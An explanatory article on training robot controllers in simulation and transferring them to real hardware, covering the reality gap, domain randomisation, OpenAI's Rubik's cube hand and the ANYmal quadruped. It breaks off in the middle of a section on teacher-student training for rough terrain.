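# Training robots in simulation and evolving their bodies: transfer to the real world, unexpected behaviour and cheating

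## How robots are trained in simulation, and why the result may fail in reality

In simulation-based robot training, engineers develop a robot's controller, and sometimes its body, inside a computer model of the physical world before running it on a real machine. The controller, called a policy, is usually a neural network and turns what the robot senses into motor commands. The computer model, called a simulator, calculates in small time steps how bodies move under forces and contacts. Engineers call the move from simulator to hardware sim-to-real transfer, or zero-shot transfer if the policy gets no further training afterwards. Engineers have prepared four-legged robots, racing drones, robot hands and humanoids this way. Since the 1990s, researchers have also used simulators to evolve creatures and machines whose shape nobody designed.

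Experience on real robots is slow and expensive to collect. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, cite Google's robot-control model RT-1, for which recording roughly 130,000 demonstrations took 13 robots and 17 months. A simulated robot can fall thousands of times without breaking and can be reset to any position instantly. NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes a current simulator that runs thousands of copies of a scene in parallel on a graphics processor. The policy and the simulated world exchange data entirely on that chip, so no time is spent moving it to and from the main processor. Its predecessor, Isaac Gym, had already cut training for complex robot tasks from days to hours.

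### The simulation loop

The simulator keeps a complete description of the simulated world, called the state, which includes the position and velocity of each joint and loose object. In each cycle, a sensor model computes from the state what the robot's cameras, joint encoders or touch sensors would report. The policy turns that observation into commands, a motor model turns the commands into forces, and the physics engine computes the state a moment later. With a time step of two milliseconds, ten seconds of walking take 5,000 physics steps, though the policy usually issues a new command only every few steps.

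MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter in the documentation of a physics engine popular in robotics research, gives the equation at the centre of each step:

$$M\dot v + c = \tau + J^{T} f$$

Here $v$ is the list of joint velocities and $\dot v$ their accelerations. $M$ describes the robot's inertia, and $c$ combines gravity and the forces that arise from the motion itself. On the other side of the equation, $\tau$ is the force from motors, springs and anything else that pushes on the joints, while $f$ is the force from contacts and other constraints, which the matrix $J^{T}$ converts into forces on the joints. The engine can compute every term except $f$ and $\dot v$ directly from the current state and the motor commands. The hard part is finding $f$, after which the engine can solve for the acceleration with simple algebra and use numerical integration to finish the step. In one of the simplest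 schemes, it multiplies the acceleration by the time step, adds the result to the velocity, and moves each joint by the new velocity times the time step.

The simulator stores the whole state, including facts that no sensor on the real robot measures, such as the exact friction of the floor. Roboticists call this privileged information. They often use it to aid training, but the finished policy must work without it.

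### Two ways of searching for behaviour

The loop computes what a given policy does. Finding a good policy requires searching, and the cases in this field use two kinds of search.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the designers' formula produces at every step. For a walking robot it might be forward speed minus a charge for energy, with a penalty for falling. The quantity to maximise is the expected return, the sum of rewards over a trial with later rewards counting for less:

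$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor of at most 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. In the family of methods that Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, describe as the most widely used, the policy assigns probabilities to actions and tries them out with some randomness. A second network, the critic, estimates how much return to expect. The algorithm then nudges the policy's parameters so that actions which turned out better than expected become more probable, and it repeats this over very many trials.

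An evolutionary algorithm instead works on a population of candidates. It scores each one with a fitness function, keeps the best, and makes new candidates by mutating and combining them. It needs only the score from the end of each trial, not a calculation of how a small change in a parameter would alter that score. This makes it suitable for searching over a robot's morphology (its parts, their sizes and how they join), where a change may add or remove a whole leg. Searching for a body and its controller together is called co-design.

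Both methods keep whatever raises the score, including movements that work only because of an error in the simulated physics and would fail on a real floor.

### What a simulator approximates

Such errors are unavoidable. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete list of them, covering dynamics, sensing, motors and overall system design.

Most robot simulators treat bodies and joints as perfectly rigid, but real links bend and vibrate under load, and real joints have play. Engineers also simplify the shapes of objects so that detecting collisions takes less computation. A simulated hand may therefore grip a shape that lacks the real object's rim or groove.

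Contact causes more trouble than anything else in the mechanics. In the textbook model of hard contact, two touching bodies either press on each other or move apart, never both, and friction prevents sliding until the sideways force passes a limit. Together these conditions give an NP-hard problem, one that no known method solves quickly in every case. MuJoCo's developers complain that many popular engines therefore use poorly documented shortcuts. They instead soften the contact, letting bodies sink slightly into each other, and find the forces by convex optimisation, a kind of problem that standard methods solve reliably. They argue that this is also physically reasonable, since every real material gives a little and designers usually make the parts of a robot that touch the world soft. In *Physical AI* (2026), the Shanghai AI Laboratory's team grant that the softening does no harm in many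 tasks, but point to tight insertions, where a simulated part can slide into place although the real one would jam.

Motors are another large source of error. In most simulators, a motor instantly delivers torque in exact proportion to the command. A real motor lags, its gears have slack and dead zones, and its firmware may filter commands in ways the vendor does not disclose. Battery voltage also sags under heavy load, which lowers the maximum torque just when a fast movement needs it. These effects are so hard to describe in equations that the engineers of the four-legged robot ANYmal instead trained a neural network on measurements of the motors and used it in the simulator.

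In simulation, every command takes effect immediately and every sensor reading is current unless the programmer models delays by storing past commands and readings in the simulated state. For *Beyond Binary* (2026), a study of robot hands with touch-sensitive fingertips, the researchers filmed contacts to measure how late the touch signal reached the policy, then built that delay into training. They also found that the simulator computed the sideways part of the contact signal unreliably for their fingertip shapes. They discarded that part in simulation and on the real hand so that the two would agree, although this left the policy with less information.

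Simulated sensor noise is usually too regular. Programmers tend to add random errors of fixed size, whereas a real depth camera's errors depend on distance and surface, and whole patches of its image are missing at the edges of objects. Simulators also introduce errors by advancing time in steps. A foot moving at three metres per second travels six millimetres in a two-millisecond step, so it can sink that far into the floor before a physics engine that checks for contact only once per step pushes it back out. Smaller steps reduce the error but take more computing time. Even small integration errors add up over a long task.

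A simulated trial can also mislead even when every formula in it is right. *Physical AI* describes two ways this can happen. Training may start from positions, objects and layouts unlike those the robot will meet, and the test for success may be too lenient. For example, the test may accept a plug that reaches the right depth but would not hold.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

It is common to speak of all this as a single gap, but Aljalbout and colleagues separate two things. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one. It has a part for dynamics and a part for perception:

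$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{real}}\left[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{real}}\left[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

$T(\cdot\mid s,a)$ is the probability distribution over next states when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $O(\cdot\mid s)$ is the distribution over sensor readings in that state. $D$ is any measure of how far apart two distributions are. The formula takes the situations that occur in reality and averages how far the simulator's predictions of the next state and sensor readings are from the real ones.

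The performance gap belongs to one particular policy. It is the difference between the return that policy earns in simulation and the return it earns on the robot:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

Aljalbout and colleagues say that sim-to-real transfer aims to make the performance gap, $G_{\text{perf}}$, small, and that closing the reality gap completely is neither feasible nor necessary for this. Taken literally, this aim is too weak, because a policy that leaves the robot standing still may score equally badly in simulation and in reality and so have no performance gap. An engineer wants a high real-world score, $J_{\text{real}}$, and the performance gap measures how well the simulated score predicts it.

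Researchers can measure both gaps. For the dynamics, they can record the commands and movements of a real robot, replay the same commands in the simulator, and average the squared distance between the two paths. This needs no new trials on hardware. Checking whether the simulator is a good guide for choosing between policies takes more work, because researchers have to run several policies in both simulation and reality and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the correlation is low, a change that improves performance in simulation may help or hurt in reality, so each change has to be tested on the robot, which simulation was meant to avoid.

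### Why a policy can transfer from a wrong simulator

Anand and colleagues give an exact condition under which the best policy in simulation is also the best in reality. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The condition is

$$\arg\max_a Q_{\text{sim}}(s,a) = \arg\max_a Q_{\text{real}}(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

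An inaccurate simulator can still produce an optimal policy if the best action in simulation is also the best in reality. Suppose a simulator overstates the return of every action by a fifth. The best action stays the same, so the policy is optimal on the real robot, but its return there is lower than in simulation, which leaves a sizeable performance gap.

The condition also explains why more accurate prediction does not always lead to better behaviour. Engineers usually tune a simulator to predict motion well overall, but the choice of action may depend on a few features of the physics, and an overall measure of accuracy gives those features no extra weight. Aljalbout and colleagues review results in which models that were accurate near high-scoring behaviour gave better control than uniformly accurate models. Anand and colleagues propose adjusting the simulator's parameters to raise the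 policy's real-world return directly, whether or not the predictions improve. They have shown this only on simple simulated examples, so it is not yet a working method for robots.

Feedback also helps, because a policy receives new sensor readings at every step. If the floor is more slippery than in training and a foot slides, the next command can correct for it. This works as long as the slide leads to a situation that resembles one from training. Otherwise, the next command is likely to be worse, the robot moves further from the situations it was trained on, and the errors grow.

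### Why optimisation finds the simulator's errors

Training makes a policy much more likely to encounter the simulator's errors than it would be by chance. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a learning algorithm will use flawed physics whenever doing so improves the simulated result, and that the resulting behaviour can damage the real robot.

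An example with invented numbers shows that this happens even when the simulator's errors average out to zero. Each candidate policy has a true score, which it would earn in reality, and a simulated score, which is the true score plus an error. The true score and the error are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the simulated score of a randomly picked candidate is right on average. A designer generates 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest simulated score.

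*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the expected largest of $n$ standard normal draws, $(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n) + 0.942)^4$, which comes to 3.24 for $n = 1{,}000$. A candidate's score in simulation is the sum of two independent standard normals, its true score and the simulation error, so it has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The winner's expected score in simulation is therefore about $3.24 \times 1.41 \approx 4.6$. Its expected true score is only half of that, about 2.3, because the true score and the error have the same spread and so contribute equally, on average, to the winning total.

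| Candidates tried | Winner's simulated score | Winner's expected true score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

More search still produces a better robot in this example, so the simulator is useful, but the overestimate also grows, from 1.1 to 3.4. Doubling the spread of the simulator's errors raises the simulated score of the best of 1,000 candidates to about 7.2, while its true score falls to about 1.4.

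The same effect occurs in decisions generally. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) proved that whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. They recommend lowering the estimates by Bayesian methods before comparing them. Halving the simulated score in the illustration is a correction of that kind.

Muratore and colleagues derived a version for training in randomly varied simulators. Let $\xi$ stand for the physical parameters of one simulated world, such as masses and friction, and let $\hat J_n(\theta)$ be the average return of a policy with parameters $\theta$ over $n$ sampled worlds. Then

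$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\right] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right] \ge 0$$

The left-hand term is the score training appears to reach, averaged over possible samples of worlds. The right-hand term is the best score any policy could achieve over all worlds. The difference, which they call the simulation optimisation bias, is never negative and shrinks as $n$ grows. They used an estimate of the remaining shortfall to decide when to stop training, and the resulting policies balanced a ball on a plate and a pole on a cart in reality without further training. However, they assume that the real world is drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones, so their analysis does not cover physical effects missing from all the simulations.

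Real training is more vulnerable to simulator errors than the bell-curve illustration suggests. The algorithm moves step by step in whatever direction raises the score, instead of drawing candidates independently, so it can move towards an error and stay there. Errors in a physics engine also don't follow a bell curve. Most movements produce small errors, but a few produce enormous ones, for instance when overlapping bodies fly apart with energy that has no physical source. A gait that exploits one such error can outscore every gait that doesn't, and researchers have collected many cases of this. As a quick check, *Physical AI* recommends replaying successful runs with a smaller time step or slightly altered contact settings and discarding any behaviour that stops working.

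### Four remedies

Engineers can make the simulator more accurate, mainly by system identification, which means measuring the real robot to set the simulator's parameters. They can use domain randomisation, varying the simulated physics or images during training so that the policy works under a range of conditions. They can let the policy adapt on the robot, using recent sensor readings to infer the robot's current load or the surface it is on. They can also add real data to the training.

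System identification can only estimate properties that affect the movements it measures. Slow motion in free air reveals little about how fast a motor responds, and a grasp that never slips reveals little about sliding friction. It also cannot add a mechanism that the model lacks. If the simulator treats a gripper pad as rigid, for example, adjusting the friction value will not make the pad soft. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) describes the reverse approach, which reprograms the low-level motor controller so that the real motor behaves like the idealised one in the simulator.

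Domain randomisation replaces the return in one world by the average return over a distribution $p$ of worlds,

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[J(\pi_\theta;\xi)\right]$$

and its difficulty lies in choosing $p$. If the range is too narrow, reality may fall outside it. If it is too wide, the policy becomes cautious and gives away performance. Designers still set the ranges largely by experience, though OpenAI's robot hand used an automatic scheme that widened them as the policy improved. Moderate variety can be worth more than fidelity. *Physical AI* reports an experiment in which policies trained on a set of loose variations of a real scene succeeded in that scene 90% of the time, against 25% for policies trained on one faithful copy.

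Real data helps least when it is simply mixed with simulated data. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) argues that this must fail when the simulator is severely biased, because the algorithm treats incorrect simulated transitions as true. It proposes a statistical correction that keeps the benefit of plentiful simulated data without its bias.

Most successful projects combine several of these remedies, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. He and Xu call for experiments that remove the remedies one at a time under matched conditions. They find that the gap between simulation and reality is widest for soft objects such as cloth and rope. In a 2018 experiment they review, a policy trained with randomised images and physics managed the easiest cloth task on a real arm about 90% of the time, but folded a cloth diagonally only about 40% of the time.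 In the soft-object studies, increasing the randomisation narrowed the gap least. Researchers had more success transferring something other than a complete policy, such as a single flinging motion that they then tuned on the real robot.

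## OpenAI's robot hand and the Rubik's cube

In October 2019 OpenAI showed a five-fingered robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. OpenAI had trained the neural networks that controlled the hand entirely in simulation, and the project became the best-known test of domain randomisation. Most of the effort went into transfer from simulation to the real hand. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the team started in May 2017 and had a simulated hand solving the cube by July of that year, but it took another 27 months to get the real hand to do it.

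### Random images, then random physics

Roboticists had added noise to simulators since the 1990s, and two earlier experiments at OpenAI took the idea much further. In the first, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single webcam image (*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*). The training images came from a crude renderer, and each had a different camera position, different lights, different textures on every surface and up to ten other objects on the table. The textures were random plain colours, gradients and checks, with no attempt at realism. The team hoped that after training on enough varied images, the network would treat real ones as just another variation.

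The network located simple shapes in real images to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot arm guided by its estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts on cluttered tables. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers used fewer than 1,000 textures. Training without the extra objects raised the error on cluttered scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Leaving out random image noise made almost no difference.

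Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, did the same with physics. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomised 95 physical parameters, including the mass of each arm segment, the height of the table and the friction of the puck, which varied fifty-fold. The right push depends on this friction, which the arm cannot sense. They therefore gave the policy a memory by using an LSTM, a neural network that carries information from one time step to the next. The policy could then infer the physical parameters from how the puck responded to earlier pushes.

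On the real arm, the policy with memory succeeded in 89% of 28 trials, close to its 91% in simulation. A policy without memory succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and one trained without randomisation failed all ten of its trials. Randomising timing and sensor noise mattered more than randomising mass. Success fell to 29% when the researchers stopped varying the delay between commands and to 25% when they left out sensor noise, but only to 64% when they fixed the masses of the arm. The policy also worked with a bag of crisps attached under the puck, which no simulation had included, and it learned on its own to tip the puck up on one side before sliding it into place.

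### The block-turning hand of 2018

Handling an object within one hand is harder, because the fingers must repeatedly release and regrip it without dropping it. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial humanoid hand driven by tendons. The hand had to turn a block on its palm to one target orientation after another, up to 50 in a row. The reward at each step was the reduction in the angle between the block and its target, plus 5 for reaching the target and minus 20 for dropping the block.

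The simulator copied the hand only roughly, for example by turning the joints directly instead of pulling on tendons. The researchers varied masses by up to 50% and friction by up to 30%. They also added delays, slack in the motors, brief losses of tracking and small random pushes on the block to stand in for effects that the simulator lacked. They left out the hand's touch sensors, whose readings depended on air pressure, temperature and other things that were hard to simulate. With all this variation, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience to reach the level it reached in three years without it, or 50 hours of computing instead of 1.5.

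In ten trials on the real hand, the policy made a median of 13 turns, compared with the maximum of 50 in simulation. For a policy trained without any randomisation, the median was 0. It was 2 when training left out only the varied physics, or only the stand-ins for effects missing from the simulator.

The policy learned many human grips without being shown any human examples. It tended to use the little finger for precise pinches, because on this hand that finger can move in one more way than the index, middle and ring fingers. Some failures came from details missing from the simulator, such as a screw hole that caught the edge of the block. The hand never managed more than a few turns in a row with a ball.

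### How the cube system divides the work

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) split the work of solving the cube between a conventional program and two neural networks. The program, Kociemba's algorithm, works out which faces to turn and in what order. One network, the policy, controls the fingers. The program gives it one sub-goal at a time, either a rotation (turning the top face by 90 degrees) or a flip (bringing another face to the top). The other network estimates the cube's position and orientation from three cameras.

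Before training, the team sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands and found visible differences in how the joints moved. They added tendons and pulleys to the simulated fingers and adjusted the model until the movements matched more closely. In ten trials on the real hand with a simplified cube, these changes raised the average number of successful face rotations from 4.8 to 14.3.

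The OpenAI team built the simulated cube from 26 separate pieces. With sharp edges, the pieces jammed too easily when a face was slightly out of line, so the team bevelled the edges by 1.4 mm. They otherwise matched the real cube only roughly and relied on randomisation to cover the remaining differences.

The policy is an LSTM network with about 14 million parameters. Every 0.08 seconds it chooses one of 11 possible movements for each of the hand's 20 controllable joints, using the fingertip positions, the state of the cube and the current sub-goal. During training, its critic also received information unavailable to the policy, including the exact position and speed of everything in the simulation. The policy trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months.

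Face angles were hard to measure with cameras because a plain centre sticker looks the same after a quarter turn, so the team cut a corner off each centre sticker. In most experiments, though, they used a cube with built-in sensors that sent the face angles over Bluetooth, and relied on the cameras only for the position and orientation of the whole cube. Randomised images were essential here too. A vision network trained without them misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation but by 129 degrees in reality. With them, the errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees in reality.

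### Automatic domain randomisation

For the 2018 hand, the team had spent months adjusting the randomisation ranges by hand and checking the results on the robot. Automatic domain randomisation sets the ranges during training. Each parameter has a lower and an upper boundary, and both start at the same value, so training begins in a single simulated world calibrated to the real robot. About half of the trials are then ordinary training, with every parameter drawn at random from its current range. The other half test the boundaries:

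1. The algorithm picks a parameter at random, and one of its two boundaries.
2. It fixes the parameter at that boundary and draws all the others from their ranges.
3. It runs the policy and records how many sub-goals the policy achieves.
4. Once it has 240 results for that boundary, it takes their average. If the average is 20 or more, it moves the boundary outwards by 0.02. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the boundary inwards by 0.02. Otherwise the boundary stays where it is. The algorithm then discards the results and starts collecting again.

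The step of 0.02 applies to a scaled version of each parameter, $\lambda$. For the width of the cube, $x$, the conversion is

$$x = x_0\, e^{0.15\lambda}$$

where $x_0$ is the default width, about 57 mm. The table follows this parameter through six updates, with invented averages.

| Boundary tested | Average sub-goals | Decision | New range of $\lambda$ | New range of widths (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
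| Upper, 0 | 26 | widen | 0 to 0.02 | 57.00 to 57.17 |
| Lower, 0 | 24 | widen | −0.02 to 0.02 | 56.83 to 57.17 |
| Upper, 0.02 | 21 | widen | −0.02 to 0.04 | 56.83 to 57.34 |
| Upper, 0.04 | 15 | keep | −0.02 to 0.04 | 56.83 to 57.34 |
| Upper, 0.04 | 9 | narrow | −0.02 to 0.02 | 56.83 to 57.17 |
| Upper, 0.02 | 22 | widen | −0.02 to 0.04 | 56.83 to 57.34 |

The average at an unchanged boundary can fall, as in the fifth row, when the ranges of other parameters widen and make the task harder. By the end of training, the simulated cubes measured between 49 and 66 mm. Reaching that range in steps this small takes about 50 net widenings on each side, or at least 12,000 test trials per boundary. Simulated gravity by then ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², around the true value of 9.8.

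Starting with narrow ranges also speeds up learning. In simulation, policies trained on fixed ranges learned more slowly than the one whose ranges grew, and the wider the fixed ranges, the slower they learned.

The method can only vary parameters that the simulator contains. To imitate effects the simulator leaves out, the team used a second neural network to disturb the policy's commands and push on the cube. They gave this network new random weights in every trial and never trained it. When policies were moved from one simulation to another, those trained with the random network did better than those trained against opponents that had learned to make them fail. Akkaya and colleagues think this is because random networks provide more variety.

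### What the real hand achieved

The researchers first returned to the block, running ten real trials for each policy:

| Policy | Mean turns in simulation | Mean turns on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, as measured in 2018 | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| Same policy, tested again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| Hand-chosen ranges, 14 days of training | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days of training | 40.5 | 13.3 |
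| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The two 14-day policies are the fairest comparison, because they differed only in their randomisation. The policy trained on manually chosen ranges scored higher in simulation, where the test favoured it by using the same ranges, but it did worse on the real hand. The 2018 policy did much worse in 2019, probably because the team had since modified both the hand and the simulation.

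For the cube, the team again ran ten trials per policy. They started each trial with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as hard for the fingers as solving a scrambled cube but easier to set up. Every trial used the same randomly drawn scramble, which took 26 quarter turns and 17 flips, for a total of 43 sub-goals. A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or spent more than 128 seconds on one sub-goal.

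| Policy | Source of face angles | Mean sub-goals achieved | Reached halfway | Completed the scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | sensors in cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | sensors in cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, several months | sensors in cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Same policy | cameras | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

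OpenAI's widely quoted success rates, 60% for scrambles needing 15 rotations and 20% for the hardest, needing 26, come from the same ten trials. Six trials got through the first 15 rotations, and two of those got through all 26. One other trial fell a single sub-goal short of finishing. With so few trials, the rates are very uncertain. The standard 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88% for the 60% rate and about 3% to 56% for the 20% rate.

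The word "hardest" should also be read as referring to the length of the sequence, which determines the difficulty for the fingers. The sequence was as long as the hardest solutions. No position of the cube needs more than 26 quarter turns to solve, and only about three positions are known to need that many, so a random scramble almost never produces one.

The policy could often recover from its own mistakes. When it turned the wrong face, it usually turned it back, and when a face stuck, it often tried another grip. The team also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still completed several rotations and flips under each of these conditions, although it had not trained under any of them. The team did not measure how much worse it performed.

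### Does the memory identify the physics?

Akkaya and colleagues expected that a policy trained in so many different worlds could not memorise a solution for each, and would have to infer during a trial which world it was in and adjust. The network's parameters stay fixed after training, so any adaptation has to take place in the LSTM's memory.

The researchers tested this in 10,000 simulated trials of 50 flips each. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around four seconds. When they erased the policy's memory after the tenth flip, the next flip was slower, and then the times recovered. When they changed the physics instead, the policy slowed down and failed more often for a while. After they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined.

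The robot starts slowly partly because the cube begins in a random position in the hand. Erasing the memory in the middle of a trial, when the cube was already well placed, caused a much smaller delay, which is the better measure of what the memory contributes.

The researchers then trained a separate small network to predict, from the LSTM's internal values alone, whether the simulated cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were no better than chance at the start of a trial, but more than 80% were correct within five seconds. For the cube's mass, accuracy was only 50 to 60%, perhaps because mass matters less when turning faces. In the block task, size predictions were 68% accurate for a policy trained on narrow ranges and 83% for one trained on wide ranges. These results suggest that the memory holds information about the physics that it was not trained to store. The erasure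 test showed that the policy depends on its memory, but not which of this information it uses.

Evidence from the real hand is weaker. In 2018, block-turning policies without memory had medians of 3 and 3.5 turns, compared with 13 for the one with memory. But the team ran those tests at different times, on a hand that often broke and behaved differently after repairs. The 2018 policy later fell from 18.8 turns to 4.0, which shows that changes in the equipment can produce a difference just as large.

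### The dispute over "solving" the cube

OpenAI's announcement began, "We've trained a pair of neural networks to solve the Rubik's Cube". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, called the post misleading. According to Design News' *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*, he objected mainly that an existing algorithm had worked out the solution. *Cube Controversy* summarises other critics' complaints about the sensors inside the cube, and notes that after thousands of simulated years of training, the robot could only manipulate this puzzle.

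OpenAI had already answered the first point in its announcement, which names Kociemba's algorithm and explains in a footnote that the project was about perception and dexterity. The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed* similarly argued that handling the cube is far more impressive than running an old algorithm. Marcus had reason to complain about the wording, since a lay reader would easily conclude that the networks had learned the puzzle. But using a solver does not make the finger movements any easier, so the robotics result stands.

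The sensors matter more. The announcement gives the 60% and 20% success rates without mentioning that they depended on the cube with sensors. With cameras alone, the rates were 20% and 0%, which only the technical paper reports. The announcement includes the low success rate but, unlike the paper, doesn't mention that it was based on ten trials.

The announcement also overstates what randomisation did when it says the automatic method "frees us from having an accurate model of the real world". The method reduced the need for an accurate model of the cube, but the team still needed a good model of the hand. Correcting the simulated hand had roughly tripled the number of face rotations on the simplified cube.

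### Later hands

Later researchers used less equipment and a wider range of objects. In *Visual Dexterity*, Chen, Tippur and colleagues (2022) trained a hand in simulation to turn objects with complex shapes that it had not encountered before. The hand used a single ordinary depth camera, whereas OpenAI had needed a cage of cameras and motion-capture equipment. It took a median of about seven seconds to turn an object to a new orientation. It could also work facing downwards, with only its fingers keeping the object from falling.

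Turning an object in the hand is still a standard test. *From Simple to Complex Skills* (2025) uses it as a case study in building complex skills from simpler ones. Researchers have also returned to using touch, which OpenAI left out in 2018. The robot hands in the *Beyond Binary* study, for example, use it.

How much to measure the real robot and how much to randomise the simulation is still an open question. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) compared the two approaches on a simulated pendulum, using a second simulation, whose mass and length the learner did not know, in place of the real robot. Ten measured trials recovered most of the lost performance. Randomising over a wide range that included the true values gave almost no improvement, because a policy trained across the whole range was mediocre on any particular pendulum. However,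 the pendulum had only two unknowns, and the simulator could represent both exactly. A hand turning a cube has far more, and a rigid-body simulator cannot represent some of them, such as how soft fingertips deform. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomisation to be most useful in such cases, but they have not yet tested this.

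## The four-legged robot ANYmal

ANYmal is a dog-sized, four-legged robot with three electric motors in each leg. Since 2019, a group at ETH Zurich has published a series of walking policies for it, trained in simulation and run on the real robot without further training. The group began by measuring the part of the robot that simulators modelled least accurately, whereas OpenAI's team had relied heavily on randomisation to get its cube policy onto a real hand.

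### A motor model learned from data

ANYmal's motors are harder to simulate than its links. The links are stiff and turn on good ball bearings, so the usual equations describe them well. Each joint, however, contains a series elastic actuator, in which an electric motor turns a gearbox and the gearbox twists a spring. A command passes through several control loops before it becomes torque, and both the electronics and mechanics add delays that no sensor measures directly. An earlier model of these actuators, built from equations, had nearly a hundred parameters.

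Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, used a small neural network instead. It predicts the torque at a joint from six numbers: the gap between the joint's commanded and actual angles, and its velocity, each measured now, 0.01 seconds ago and 0.02 seconds ago. To collect training data, the team made the robot's feet trace waves at 1 to 25 cycles per second, striking the ground, while people disturbed the robot by hand. Recording all twelve motors 400 times a second gave over a million samples in less than four minutes. On samples held back from training, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for an idealised motor that delivers any torque instantly.

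In the simulator, the policy chooses a target angle for each joint, the network turns the targets into torques, and the physics engine computes the movement. The team also varied the simulated robot's masses by up to 15%, because the robot's design files left out cables and electronics. Training a walking policy took about four hours on a desktop computer.

The team then trained one policy of the same kind with the idealised motor and another with a model built from equations, which they had spent more than a week tuning. On the real robot, neither policy could take a step without falling, and the legs shook violently. Only the motor model differed, so this is unusually clear evidence of which part of the simulator mattered.

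The policy trained with the network did better than the best earlier controller for ANYmal, which engineers had designed by hand. The first four rows of the table come from a 30-second test with random changes of speed and direction. The last row compares the old speed record with a separate policy trained for fast running.

| Measure | Earlier controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in speed (m/s) | 0.231 | 0.143 |
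| Average error in turning rate (rad/s) | 0.278 | 0.174 |
| Average torque (newton-metres) | 11.7 | 8.23 |
| Average mechanical power (watts) | 97.3 | 78.1 |
| Top speed (m/s) | 1.2 | 1.5 |

By these figures, the earlier controller's speed error was about 62% higher, although the paper's text gives 95%. The power saving was measured against the earlier controller's trot, its only gait that could reach 1 m/s. Its most efficient gait, a slower walk, needed about as much power as the learned policy, though more torque. The learned policy saved torque by keeping the robot's knees 10 to 15 degrees straighter, a posture in which the robot would have fallen far more often under the earlier controller.

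Another policy learned to get up after a fall. This is hard to plan by hand because the robot may touch the ground, or its own legs, almost anywhere. The team placed ANYmal in nine positions, including one nearly upside down, and it righted itself from all nine. The policies kept working during three months of heavy use, even after the team fitted a new drive with a spring three times stiffer than the original.

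The network replaces the motor equations entirely. The makers of the racing drone Swift instead used residual models, which correct the errors of an existing physical model.

### A teacher with full information and a student without it

These policies walked only on flat floors. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) describes a policy trained for rough ground that works without cameras or touch sensors. It receives only joint measurements and estimates of how the body is tilted and moving, so the robot detects a step by hitting it.

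When the researchers trained such a policy directly by reinforcement learning, it never learned to balance properly and could not climb a slope or a step. They therefore divided the training into two stages.

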